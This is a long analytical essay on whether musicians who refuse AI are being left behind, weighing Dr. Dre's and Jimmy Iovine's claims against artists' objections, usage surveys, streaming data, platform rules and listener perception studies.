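Dre spoke up about two weeks after these admissions, in an interview with him and Jimmy Iovine that The New York Times published on 23 August, according to Waworuntu (2026), in *Dr. Dre says he’s “embracing” AI in music production in latest interview*. Stereogum reports that Dre arrived late, while Iovine was already praising AI. Iovine said he saw no downside. He admitted there would be some bad music, but said there is bad music now and gifted people would make better records with AI. He blamed the hostility to AI on the AI companies, which he thought were terrible at communicating.

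Dre said he thought the only people who see AI as a threat are "the people who have trouble creating". In the same remarks, he compared critics of AI with opponents of the drum machine and said, "Some people are afraid of learning new things." He confirmed that he was already trying AI on music he had just made.

In Mix's *Dr. Dre, Jimmy Iovine Advocate for Use of AI Tools* (2026), Iovine says there are many "closet AI producers" and Dre agrees: "They're using it, they just don't want to admit it." Fenix and Tyga were two recent examples, and Mason's account of studio sessions also supports the claim.

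Artists also have practical reasons to hide their use of AI. The Recording Academy considers AI-assisted music for Grammys but excludes music and vocals generated entirely by AI. The streaming service Tidal plans to withhold royalties from fully AI-generated tracks, and the online music store Bandcamp bans music made wholly or substantially by AI, according to The Next Web. An artist who used AI for one guitar solo might reasonably worry about how a service would classify the song.

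Dre was only slightly more open than the producers he described. He did not name any tool or say whether any record he has released contains AI. He and Iovine also did not discuss the artists whose recordings trained the song generators. This is a large omission, because a musician who has no trouble creating can still object to how a company obtained its recordings.

Dre and Jimmy Iovine have long-standing business interests in music. Iovine's label Interscope backed Dre's solo albums in the 1990s, years before the two men sold Beats to Apple. On its streaming service, Apple plans to label songs made with AI platforms. Dre has sold some of his music income, and The Next Web mentions no stake in an AI company.

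It is hard to say which way these interests would push him, because someone who earns money from old recordings could lose listeners to generated songs but still gain from licensing the recordings for training. Stereogum mocked the pair as billionaires helping AI companies with their public relations. Wealth may well make it easier to be relaxed about AI, but neither Dre's wealth nor his critics' supposed lack of creativity would make their arguments wrong.

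Brian Zisook, a co-founder of the streaming service Audiomack, complained instead that supporters of AI were all reading from "the EXACT SAME SCRIPT", according to Okayplayer's *Dr. Dre’s Stance on A.I. Draws Criticism*. Their arguments were similar. Dre cited the drum machine, Tyga and Ye cited Auto-Tune, and all three called AI a tool. But people who agree often repeat each other's best argument, and Zisook's post gives no evidence of coordination.

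### Whether the objectors lack creativity

DJ Quik, a rapper and producer from Compton like Dre, called AI in music appropriation and "a total violation of culture". He said nobody can recreate a person who is "still here doing what they do". *West Coast Rap Legend Trashes Any Artist Using AI in Their Music* (Catlin, 2026) contrasts his remarks with Dre's, but Quik does not seem to have been responding to Dre. Quik and Dre are old rivals for recognition, and Quik wrote in 2022 that he deserved to be where Dre is.

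Quik objects that a computer lacks his nuances and mispronounces words, which better software could fix. But he also said he would rather have bad human material than good AI material, so no improvement in the software would fully resolve his objection. He disagrees with Dre, who thinks a record can be judged without regard to how someone made it.

The objection to shortcuts that Consequence reported from Thomas Bangalter of Daft Punk is close to Cube's. Other objectors care about different things:

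- The singer SZA learned in June 2026 that Suno had trained on 238 of her songs, and condemned any musician who supports the company. TV One's *Notable Artists Who Have Publicly Opposed A.I. Music* says she is especially concerned with protecting Black artists, writers and producers.
- The rapper Ben Reilly argues that hip-hop depends on artists telling the truth about their own lives. An artificial artist can have an origin story only if somebody programs one, writes Reilly (2026), in *AI is the opposite of hip-hop*.

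Reilly's argument is much stronger against TaTa than against Dre, because Dre could run a beat through AI without changing a word of a rapper's story. SZA's argument is the hardest for Dre to answer with a remark about creativity, since Suno could have wanted her songs only because she had created them.

Kenny Beats, a producer who has worked with SZA, was still attacking Suno after the podcast, though he wasn't replying to Dre. In an interview with the critic Anthony Fantano, he challenged the company's staff and chief executive to a fight, according to VICE's *Hip-Hop Producer Kenny Beats Challenges AI Music CEO to a Fight*. He has also accused Suno of stealing from struggling musicians.

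Quik and SZA are creative by any ordinary standard, so they, like Cube and Bangalter, are counterexamples to Dre's "only". Dre could defend the claim by saying that real creators don't object, but that would make it true by definition and uninformative about the critics.

Dre also changed his wording, from people who see AI as a threat in August to people who are mad about it in November. The rapper and producer Tyler, the Creator is a good counterexample to the November statement but not the August one. He says he isn't scared of AI because it knows only what he has already made and will never catch up with him, but he still wants it to leave the arts alone and work on potholes and smog. Timbaland's position is the reverse, since he supports AI and says it probably affects him more than anyone.

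Supporters of AI also have mixed motives. The rapper 50 Cent liked AI versions of his old songs, but he sounded more resigned than inspired when he said that he doesn't like fights he can't win and doesn't think anyone can beat AI.

Dre may have meant that less creative musicians are more likely to object. This could be true, but testing it would require a broad sample of musicians rather than a list of famous names, and a measure of creativity that didn't depend on the musicians' opinions of AI. Sales and awards would be poor measures of creativity. The public list is also misleading because some of the people Dre has in mind hide their use of AI.

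### Whether the objectors are old

Dre's explanation about age has a weakness regardless of the artists' actual ages. Reluctance to learn might explain why an older producer avoids complicated AI software, but it does not explain Cube's objection that prompting is too easy.

The artists and producers who have taken a fairly clear position do not divide neatly by age:

| | Mostly in favour of using AI in music | Mostly opposed |
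|---|---|---|
| Born before 1980 | Dr. Dre, Jimmy Iovine, Timbaland, 50 Cent | Ice Cube, DJ Quik, Young Guru, Thomas Bangalter |
| Born in 1980 or later | Tyga, Fenix Flexin, Bryson Tiller | Tyler, the Creator, SZA, Doja Cat, Kenny Beats, Ken Carson, Destroy Lonely |

The older group is evenly split, while most of the younger group opposes AI. Ken Carson and Destroy Lonely, both in their mid-twenties, are among the bluntest critics. Carson said in 2024 that AI songs "stink", and Lonely told Complex in 2023 that he would not listen to a fake song because robots have no feelings. Contrary to Dre's generalisation, VICE says that many older musicians have embraced AI while many newer ones find it antithetical to making art.

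The table overrepresents artists who are famous or angry, because journalists mostly quote them. It also leaves out artists with mixed views. Cash Cobain, a young Bronx rapper and producer, accepts using AI for a voice or sound but thinks it is unfair to generate a whole song. Pharrell Williams, who is in his fifties, calls AI a utility but has said "We wouldn't use AI to write a song."

A$AP Rocky came close to agreeing with both Dre and Cube in an interview published in October. Complex's *ASAP Rocky Shares His Take on AI in Music* reports that he prefers to work by hand with musicians and producers, which he called "the right way". But he saw a use for AI in removing the vocals from a track so someone else could rap over it. As for people who only write a prompt, he asked, "who am I to say what's standard and what's not?"

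Listeners' opinions can also change too quickly for age to explain. Luminate, which compiles music sales and streaming data, surveyed listeners and found that interest in AI music fell between May and November 2025 as some went from a positive view to a negative one. About a third were indifferent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Something other than age must have put off those who turned negative, perhaps the amount of generated music they were hearing.

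Older musicians may still be somewhat more opposed to AI. To test this, a survey would have to put the same questions to a representative sample of musicians of different ages. It would also have to ask separately about songs generated from prompts, AI-assisted production and training data, because a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old who both say they oppose AI may be objecting to different things.

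## Are musicians who refuse AI being left behind?

Dre warned that people who don't get used to AI will be left behind. He could have meant that most musicians will use it, that those who use it will make more or better music, or that those who refuse will earn less. He may believe all three, but each claim needs its own evidence.

A good survey can show how many musicians use AI. Showing that AI improves their work is harder, because researchers would have to compare similar musicians working with and without it and have listeners judge the results blind. To measure the effect on income, researchers would ideally give AI tools and training to randomly chosen musicians, then compare their earnings over several years with those of musicians who got neither. No such study seems to exist, so the evidence on income is indirect.

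### How many musicians use AI

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 report very different rates of AI use among musicians, partly because they count different things. The highest figure, 87 percent, comes from LANDR's *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025). LANDR asked 1,241 people from its own community about AI anywhere in their workflow, including promotion, so a singer who used AI only for cover art would count. The company sells AI mastering, the final adjustment of a recording's sound before release, and it warns that "traditionalists risk being left behind". Its evidence is that most AI users are adding more tools, which doesn't show that musicians who avoid AI are losing work.

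Other software companies surveyed their own customers. Muse Group's *Do Musicians Really Hate AI?* reports that 70 percent of 1,200 people who use its music apps already use AI tools. In Moises and Water & Music's *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026), two-thirds of the 1,525 respondents said they had used AI for music-related work in the past year. About 80 percent of respondents came through Moises, an app known for stem separation, so it is slightly odd that the two-thirds figure was not higher. Some who did not report using AI may not think of stem separation as AI.

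Tracklib has the opposite interest, because it sells human-made music for sampling. Its survey, *Music Producers & AI 2025* (2025), asked 1,734 of its social media followers whether they currently used AI in music production, and 32 percent said yes. According to Tracklib's *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025), 6 percent of producers use fully generative tools. But in the survey's chart, that 6 percent appears to be a share of only the producers who use AI, which would be about 2 percent of everyone asked.

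Two societies that collect royalties for songwriters surveyed their members by email. These members had no particular reason to like music software. Teosto's *AI in the music industry 2025* (2025) covers 1,108 people in Finland, and SGAE's *Estudio sobre el impacto económico y social de la IA* (2025) covers 1,257 in Spain. Both societies want AI companies to pay songwriters, so evidence of harm helps them more than a high or low rate of AI use. The surveys date from the winter of 2024–25, and AI use has probably grown since.

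Inglis's *AI & Music Tech In 2026* reports on a survey of almost 1,200 readers and contacts of the recording magazine Sound On Sound, most of them experienced professionals. Sonarworks, which sells an AI vocalist, paid for the survey.

| Survey | What counted as using AI | Share using AI | Share generating whole songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANDR | Any part of the workflow, including promotion | 87% | 29% use song generators, often only for parts |
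| Muse Group | AI tools | 70% | Not given |
| Moises and Water & Music | Music-related work in the past 12 months | 67% | About 16% |
| Teosto | Any musical activity, including marketing | 47% (35% for creating music) | 6% |
| SGAE | Any past use in musical work | 34% | Not given |
| *Music Producers & AI 2025* | Current use in production | 32% | About 2% |
| Inglis | Regular use | About 20%, with about half using it occasionally | Not given |

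Most musicians who work with software have probably tried AI by now, and to that extent Dre is right. But they mostly use it for routine work. Among the AI users in the Moises survey, 71 percent used it to separate stems and 32 percent for mixing and mastering, while 24 percent generated a full song from a prompt. Tracklib's followers used it in much the same way. A producer who uses AI to pull the vocal off an old record isn't doing what Cube complained about.

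Dre lets AI respond to music he has just made, which falls somewhere between these uses. The nearest category in the Moises survey is probably generating accompaniment or backing tracks, which 40 percent of the AI users had done, or about 27 percent of all respondents.

All these figures could be too low if some musicians hide their use of AI. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* reports that Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, has compared his product to the weight-loss drug Ozempic because everyone uses it and nobody talks about it. He benefits if people believe him. Only 6 percent of respondents to the Sound On Sound survey said they would prefer to conceal their use of AI, though people who conceal it from the public might not admit it in a magazine's survey either.

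The surveys don't support Dre's idea that resistance comes from age. Muse Group found the most opposition among musicians aged 18 to 24. In Finland, younger musicians used AI more than those over 55, but the under-35s had the most negative view of it. Among 1,792 creative professionals in Interspace Music's *Uppbeat Creator Report 2026* (2026), those aged 16 to 24 were the least likely to use AI tools. The youngest have the longest careers ahead, so they would lose the most by refusing AI if Dre is right.

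### Whether AI users make more or better music

Many users believe AI helps them. In the Moises survey, 29 percent of users said it had helped them finish more tracks and 30 percent said it had improved their production quality. SGAE found that 36 percent of its AI users felt able to create and produce more, as did 71 percent of frequent users. These are people's opinions of their own work. Nobody checked their output or asked other listeners to judge it, and people who found AI useful would naturally use it more often.

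AI may let people finish more songs, but songs were already plentiful. Music services received about 99,000 new recordings a day in 2024, up from about 45,000 in 2018, according to Luminate figures cited by SGAE. A producer who doubles his output gains little if listeners have no time for the extra songs. AI is more useful to someone with a waiting list of clients, such as a mixing engineer who can take on another job because AI has cleaned up the vocals for him.

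The most prolific AI users are not doing especially well with listeners. Rareform Audio's *AI Music Slop* summarises research in which AI accounts released twice as many tracks as human artists on average, but human-made music drew more engagement. The researchers call the accounts' method "spray and pray". Many of the people running such accounts just want royalties. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026) describes a cottage industry that mass-produces mediocre music and often passes it off as human. The industry's results are weak evidence of what a good producer could do with the same software.

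### What the surveys say about income

The Moises survey seems to support Dre. Of 983 respondents who make money from music, 26 percent said AI had increased their income in the past year and fewer than 4 percent said it had reduced it. In Teosto's survey, by contrast, about four in five respondents said AI was already reducing their income.

Differences between Finnish and American musicians probably don't explain the gap between the Teosto and Moises results. Teosto's chart shows two answers for a rise in income, two for a fall, and none for no change. In the Moises survey, 56 percent chose "no change". A Finnish songwriter whose income had not changed had no accurate answer to choose, and may have picked a small reduction if he disliked AI. Moises had a friendly sample, since most of its respondents already used or followed the company's products.

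The Moises figure also doesn't compare people who use AI with people who refuse it. Respondents answered a question about AI "as an industry-wide trend (whether or not you personally use AI)". A musician who refuses AI, but whose clients now pay extra for live musicians, could truthfully have said that AI had increased his income.

SGAE asked AI users more directly how it affected their work. Only 4 percent reported more income (10 percent among frequent users), while 23 percent reported lower costs. Saving money on a demo helps, but it is far too small an advantage to leave other musicians behind.

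SGAE also asked its members whether they agreed that anyone who doesn't adopt AI will be left out of the business, which is very close to Dre's prediction. They split almost evenly, with 38 percent agreeing and 40 percent disagreeing. But 61 percent expected AI to reduce their work or commissions, so a fair number of these composers seem to expect AI to take work even from musicians who use it.

Many musicians have little income to lose. *74% Of Musicians Earned Under $1K, 82% Can't Afford to Tour* (Houghton, 2026) reports a survey by the distributor Ditto in which 74 percent of independent musicians had earned less than $1,000 in the previous year. Detecting an effect of AI on incomes that small would require a very large sample.

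### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Musicians who use AI probably earn more than those who don't, but this would prove almost nothing about whether AI raises earnings, because the two groups already differed before tools such as Suno were available.

The Moises survey shows how this happens. It compared 461 professionals with 552 hobbyists, defined as people who earn nothing from music, and found that 78 percent of the professionals used AI, against 60 percent of the hobbyists. Professionals therefore made up about 52 percent of the users but about 31 percent of the non-users. If every professional earned $20,000 a year from music, the average user would earn about $10,400 and the average non-user about $6,300, even if AI had not raised anyone's income.

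Professionals may use more AI because they can afford the subscriptions, or because they have more vocals to clean up and more deadlines to meet. A fair comparison would follow musicians who adopted AI and musicians who refused it, matched on their experience, clients and earnings before they chose.

The economist Christos Makridis tried to avoid this problem by comparing occupations. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, he describes ranking artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, then checking whether pay, employment and hours changed differently in the more exposed occupations after late 2022. Pay did not collapse, and most of his estimates were close to zero. The results for employment were unclear, and hours changed more than pay did.

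He also used surveys that followed the same workers over time. Frequent AI users reported more job satisfaction and more burnout, but much of that link disappeared once he controlled for stable differences between individuals. A raw correlation between AI use and musicians' earnings could easily shrink in the same way.

His study is evidence against a sudden collapse in artists' pay, but it is a weak test of Dre's prediction. The ranking measures exposure to language models, which write text, while song generators are a bigger threat to a session guitarist. The study also covers only the early years.

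### Advertising and background music

Dre's prediction is most plausible for background music. A company that needs ninety seconds of guitar for a product video has little reason to care who played it. A composer who uses AI could offer ten versions in a morning, and one who doesn't might lose the job.

So far, AI is only one of several cheap sources of such music. Berklee's *BEATL x Adobe Present In Sync* (2026) surveyed 1,003 American video creators, musicians, marketers and music supervisors, with support from the software company Adobe. To find music for video, 19 percent said they used generative AI tools, while 45.5 percent saved sounds from TikTok and Instagram and 41.4 percent used YouTube's free library. The survey counted how many people used each source, so it doesn't show how many commissions composers lost.

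Evidence of lost commissions is better for illustrators and photographers than for musicians. The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* describes a British report in which nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of AI, and 58 percent of photographers had been affected. For musicians, the article gives only the share who fear for their living. Organisations representing creative workers published the report as part of a campaign for regulation, and people who had lost work were probably more willing to respond.

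A composer of background music who learns to use AI may keep up with other composers for a while. But the software that speeds up his work also lets his clients generate music themselves by typing a request, so they need him less. That is a bigger problem for him than any Dre suggested about learning new technology.

### Uploads, listening and fraud

The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detailed figures on how much AI-generated music reaches listeners. In January 2025, it received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that this had grown to nearly 90,000 by October 2026, more than half of all new tracks on peak days.

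These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams on fully generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone used bots or similar methods to collect royalties. Across the whole catalogue, the figure was 8 percent, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). If the 85 percent still holds, genuine listening to generated tracks makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams.

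AI-generated music makes up half of the uploads to Deezer but a very small share of streams, so a musician who refuses AI is not yet losing many listeners to it there. That share is growing, though. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* put it at about 0.5 percent in November 2025.

Deezer also reduces listening to generated tracks by removing them from its recommendations, so listening may be higher elsewhere. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57 percent of them had at least one fully generated track in their playlists. One track can be a tiny part of a playlist, which can hold hundreds, but the finding does mean that generated songs are reaching ordinary people, most of whom think they have none in their playlists.

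Deezer's figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks. If a successful rapper uses AI for a guitar part or a drum fill, his streams count as human. The figures therefore can't show whether musicians who use AI are gaining on those who don't, which is closer to what Dre had in mind.

### How the loss forecasts have fared

In 2024 a study for CISAC, the international confederation of songwriters' societies, estimated that up to 24 percent of music creators' revenue would be at risk from AI by 2028. CISAC's *AI could reduce music authors’ rights revenues in Spain* reports a later SGAE estimate of about 28 percent for Spain. Deezer was still repeating the international forecast in October 2026.

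Nothing published so far shows anyone losing a quarter of their revenue, and AI music makes up less than half a percent of genuine listening on Deezer. But it is too early to call the forecasts wrong. The Spanish one puts between €160 million and €180 million at risk from 2025 to 2028, and most of that, more than €100 million, falls in 2028 alone.

"At risk" is also vague, and the Spanish estimate assumes that governments do nothing to protect creators. If revenue holds up in 2028, CISAC's members could say that new laws and licences protected it. Because the forecast is compatible with either outcome, it is weak evidence for both Dre's position and Cube's.

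### Rules that penalise generated music

Some musicians who embrace AI completely now face penalties that refusers avoid. The main services treat generated music differently:

| Service | Rule | Likely cost to the musician |
|---|---|---|
| Bandcamp | Bans music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI" | No sales there |
| Tidal | Withholds royalties from fully generated tracks and tags those it detects | No royalties there |
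| Deezer | Tags fully generated tracks and leaves them out of recommendations; plans a switch that hides them from searches | Fewer listeners |
| Apple Music | Asks labels and distributors to tag AI music themselves; announced its own labels for late 2026 | Some listeners may avoid the song |
| Spotify | Adds an "AI Persona" label to profiles of artists who appear to be AI-generated | Some listeners may avoid the artist |

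According to TechRadar's *'I'm embracing it'*, the current rules are very unlikely to affect Dre, because he is a known artist with a large catalogue that predates AI. The methods he uses now are probably safe too, though Bandcamp's word "substantial" leaves some room for argument.

Listeners make a similar distinction. Deezer and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries, and 45 percent found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54 percent found it unacceptable for the artist to create a full track with little human involvement. But 80 percent wanted labels on AI-assisted music as well as on fully generated music. If streaming services required these labels, Dre's kind of record would need one too, and musicians who refuse AI could advertise that they do.

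People may not listen to music the way they tell pollsters they do. Someone who objects to AI in principle can still enjoy a catchy song, and an AI label can only put off listeners who notice it. The penalties also depend on someone detecting the AI or admitting to its use. Apple's tags are voluntary, so they rely on record labels to disclose AI use that many artists prefer to keep quiet.

### Losses that using AI would not prevent

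The Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard took its music off Spotify in 2025 to protest the Spotify chief executive's investment in a military technology company. Later that year, the press reported that an act called King Lizard Wizard was offering apparently AI-generated versions of the band's songs on Spotify under the same titles. Spotify removed the act.

The band was an easy target for imitators because it had left Spotify, so fans who searched for it there found none of its real music. Making its next album with AI would not have changed that. Artists can lose streams to imitators even if they use the latest technology themselves. Services that check who is uploading would help them, as would laws that let them act quickly.

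Streaming fraud also reduces a musician's income by the same amount whether or not he uses AI. A streaming service typically pools its subscription revenue and divides most of it according to each recording's share of streams. If generated tracks take 0.45 percent of the pool, a musician who would otherwise have received €1,000 loses €4.50. If they take 3 percent because nobody has caught the bots, he loses €30. The person running the bots can collect large sums. The Decoder reports that a man in North Carolina pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million with hundreds of thousands of generated songs.

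The best evidence of harm from competing AI comes from illustration. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese website where artists post drawings, often of characters from series such as Pokémon. Artists whose usual characters attracted more AI-generated pictures cut their own uploads more than other artists did. These artists also began to draw a wider range of characters and to avoid tags popular with AI pictures.

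The study measured picture uploads rather than income from music, but it shows that what a creator specialises in can matter a great deal. The musical equivalent would be a producer of gentle piano music for studying, who might do better to switch styles than to generate more of the same.

### A famous producer and a session player

Artists come to Dre for his judgement and his name, so rappers would still want to work with him if he ignored AI. We can therefore learn very little from his success about whether other musicians can refuse AI without hurting their careers, or whether using it would help them.

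Session players are paid to perform parts that software can now supply, so their problem is less whether they use AI than whether the producers who used to hire them do. In the Moises survey, 20 percent of AI users said it had reduced their spending on studio time or session musicians. The survey doesn't separate the two, but at least some of the savings probably came from musicians' fees.

Session work was in trouble long before AI song generators, as drummers in the 1980s knew. The National Law Review's *The Music Industry's Paradox* says that virtually no industry is left for many players from the great years of session recording, although music revenue passed $36 billion in 2024. The drummer Russ Miller blames technology that promotes unschooled musicians, which is close to Cube's complaint. Another drummer, Vinnie Colaiuta, points to the large number of independent releases. Both trends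 are older than song generators, so a fall in a session player's income today doesn't prove that AI caused it.

A guitarist could adapt by learning to edit AI-generated parts, as some drummers learned to program drum machines. But one programmer can replace several players, so not all of them can adapt this way. A guitarist might do better to rely on live shows, teaching or a sound that producers specifically ask for.

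The American Federation of Musicians is seeking protections that a musician can't secure alone. It was due to resume talks with the major record companies on 3 November 2026, according to The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026). The union wants players to be able to refuse AI uses of their performances, and to receive credit and a share of the money when labels license the recordings to AI companies. Musicians who never use AI could then still earn money from it.

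## Does AI let people without skill make good records?

Cube worries that AI lets people skip the work of learning music. Jimmy Iovine, Dre's business partner, expects gifted people to make better records with it. Both could be right, since a song generator could help beginners and experts.

To test this properly, researchers would have beginners and experienced producers make songs with and without AI, then ask listeners to rate them without knowing who made them. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Most existing experiments on AI music test whether listeners can recognise generated music and whether they like it.

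### Whether listeners can tell

The best-known result comes from the Deezer and Ipsos survey of October 2025. According to Wendel, 97 percent of the 9,000 respondents could not tell which of the three tracks they heard were fully AI-generated. All three were rock. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that two were generated and one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

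O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that listeners passed only if they judged all three tracks correctly. Someone who guessed at random would pass 12.5 percent of the time, so the listeners did worse than chance. They may have assumed that most music is human. If they had called each track human 80 percent of the time, regardless of what they heard, about 3 percent would have passed (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032).

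That guess also fits a small test O'Brien ran. He played the same tracks to ten people, who judged 43 percent of them correctly, close to the 40 percent the guess predicts. Several listeners thought one song was so terrible and so obviously AI that it had to be a trap, so they guessed it was real. The survey is good evidence that people don't expect to hear AI, but three tracks are too few to show how often generated music fools them.

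Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit up to February 2025 with songs by independent artists from a collection that researchers gathered in 2019, before Suno existed. The analysis covers 308 listeners, who heard four pairs each. Every pair had exactly one AI song, but listeners could also answer that both or neither were AI, or that they couldn't say.

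Listeners picked one song in a pair as AI-generated in 57 percent of their answers. Those answers were right 53 percent of the time when the songs were paired at random, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers paired similar songs, the answers were right 66 percent of the time, or 75 percent if the songs had lyrics. Comparing two songs in the same style probably makes the oddities of the generated one easier to hear. Listeners mentioned the vocals and lyrics most in their comments.

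Musicians did better. The odds of a correct answer were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for more than ten years as for people with less than a year's experience, after the researchers allowed for age and other differences. But in a newer test, even trained listeners showed little ability to tell AI music from human music. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 71 people with musical training 18 melodies made by humans, AI or both. The link between the true source and the listeners' guesses was statistically significant but very small. The melodies had no vocals or lyrics, which were the clues Figueiredo's listeners relied on most.

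None of these tests used Suno's newer v6 model, and listeners would probably find its songs harder to recognise as AI-made. Many songs made by humans are bad, though, so a record that sounds human isn't necessarily good.

### Ratings before and after people know

Listeners who don't know where a song came from often like generated music as much as human music. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) tested this in *When Music is Made by AI* with 1,248 German-speaking listeners of pop and electronic dance music. Those who didn't know a song's origin slightly preferred the generated songs and would have paid the same for either kind. When told a song was AI-generated, listeners appreciated it less and would have paid less for it.

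Pop listeners accounted for most of that drop, according to the same researchers' summary, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026). Disclosure made no difference in a separate experiment with 425 people that used only electronic dance music. Both experiments date from 2024, so the songs came from generators that are now at least two years old.

Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played 178 people instrumental excerpts of about a minute, all made with the AI generators Suno 3.5 and Stable Audio 2.0. They told one group that the tracks were AI, and it rated them 2.88 out of 5 on average. They told another group that the tracks were film soundtracks, and it rated them 3.18. A third group, which had to guess whether each track was human or AI, rated them 2.87. Suspecting that music is AI may therefore lower ratings as much as knowing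 it is, or the word "soundtrack" may have raised the second group's ratings by suggesting a film.

When Stammer and colleagues allowed for listeners' personalities and attitudes to AI, the gap shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that attitudes matter more than the label. However, the margin of error on the smaller figure runs from slightly below zero to 0.43, so the label could still matter as much as it first seemed. The choice of software made a clearer difference, since Suno's tracks scored 0.59 higher than Stable Audio's.

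Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe found a large gap between people's opinions of AI music and their reactions to it. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) reports that 88 percent of consumers said they preferred human-made music. After listening for up to a minute, they rated the same AI-generated song as highly when it was labeled AI as when it was labeled human. But they were still 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse AI music, even if they had enjoyed it.

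This result doesn't necessarily contradict the German one, because the two experiments measured different things. People can enjoy a generated song while it plays and still be reluctant to pay for it, replay it or recommend it. That reluctance is a serious problem for a beginner who wants a career, because careers depend on listeners coming back.

Labels can also change the experience of listening. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes report that people imagined fewer and less engaging stories while listening to the same music if they thought AI had composed it. Wu and Holmes think the label may lead listeners to infer that the music lacks meaning or intensity, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. In *AI performer bias*, Ansani et al. (2024) found that listeners liked a piano performance less when they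 believed an AI was playing. When asked to compare two identical performances, listeners described differences in rhythm and tempo, and musical expertise did not protect them from the bias.

Nobody seems to have tested whether telling listeners that a rap song was made with AI changes how much they like it. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* reviews earlier research and reports that an AI label lowered liking for classical music but not consistently for electronic music. Stammer and colleagues also cite evidence of a bias against AI among Irish folk musicians, who care a lot about tradition. Rap fans care who is speaking and whether the story is true, so an AI label would probably hurt a rapper more than a dance producer.

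Research on writing suggests that what people say they would pay for AI work may not match what they do. Abel and Johnson found that readers rated a short story lower when it was labeled as AI-written, but spent as much money and time to finish it as other readers did. Almost 40 percent then said they would have paid less for an AI story. This may not apply to music, because a reader who has started a story wants to know how it ends, while a listener has less reason to finish a song.

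### Beginners and trained musicians

Stammer's tracks are close to what Cube means by putting prompts into AI. The researchers typed requests such as "a joyful, bouncy, animated trance song" without rewriting any, and when Suno returned two versions they chose one at random. The tracks scored near the middle of the scale, which is respectable for a few seconds' work, but they had no vocals and the study included no human music for comparison.

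The songs in Figueiredo's test came from ordinary Suno users. Some had written their own lyrics or uploaded audio, and they presumably posted their better results. Their songs were hard to tell from independent artists' songs, so an untrained person can probably now make a record that sounds much like an ordinary independent release. That is a large change, and Cube is right about it. But the independent artists in the test were mostly unknown, and the test didn't measure whether anyone would want to hear the songs again.

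There is less evidence that AI closes the gap between beginners and trained musicians. *CoLyricist* (2026) describes a tool that helps people write lyrics to fit a melody. Two judges, one a professional producer, found the beginners' lyrics broadly comparable to those of experienced writers. The researchers conclude that the tool narrowed the gap, but everyone in the study used it, so they can't know how wide the gap would have been without it. The writers also had limited time, which may have held back the experienced ones.

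Beginners seem to have most trouble with judgement. *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025) followed a group of them from the first idea to releasing songs on Spotify. AI gave them ideas quickly, but they found it hard to decide which ones worked, and they eventually assembled songs from pieces of different outputs. Choosing and combining material in this way is close to a producer's ordinary job, which Dre has done for forty years.

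Knowing about music also helps people say what they want. *MusicScaffold* (2025) scored adolescents' prompts from 1 to 5 for specificity. Those who simply typed a request averaged 1.53, and most of their prompts mentioned only one aspect of the music. Those who used software that guided them through the choices averaged 3.00. These scores don't measure the quality of the songs, and a specific prompt can still produce a dull one.

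Cube and Iovine could both be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose listeners rate a generator's typical song 6 out of 10. A beginner who makes 2s alone can now release 6s. A producer who already makes 8s has no use for a 6, but the generator might suggest something that turns one of his 8s into a 9. Both have improved, and the gap between them has shrunk from six points to three.

The listening tests offer some evidence that AI improves a beginner's work, but nobody seems to have measured whether it improves a producer's. Holly Herndon, who uses custom AI models extensively in her music, is probably the sort of artist Iovine has in mind. She told O'Brien that people won't necessarily care about "polished kitsch" just because anyone can make it. Her career shows that a serious musician can make good use of AI, but not that AI has made her records better.

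### What users learn, and whether the song feels like theirs

Someone who uses a generator might learn about music from it or never bother to learn. *Differentiated Empowerment and Boundary Effects of AI-Assisted Music Learning* combines earlier studies of AI in music education. In nine studies with 1,790 participants, AI improved creativity by an average of 1.2 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for any teaching method. But the results vary so much that a new study's result could plausibly fall anywhere from a harm of 2.6 standard deviations to a benefit of 5, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen to any particular student.

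Zhuang and Li (2026), in *The influence of collaborative music creation supported by generative artificial intelligence*, studied 405 university students in China. Composing in groups with AI increased the students' interest in creative work, confidence and opinion of their own creative ability. Students may feel more capable because the software is capable, without becoming more skilled themselves. But their interest still matters, because some people who start with a generator may go on to learn an instrument they would otherwise never have picked up, and Cube overlooks them in his complaint.

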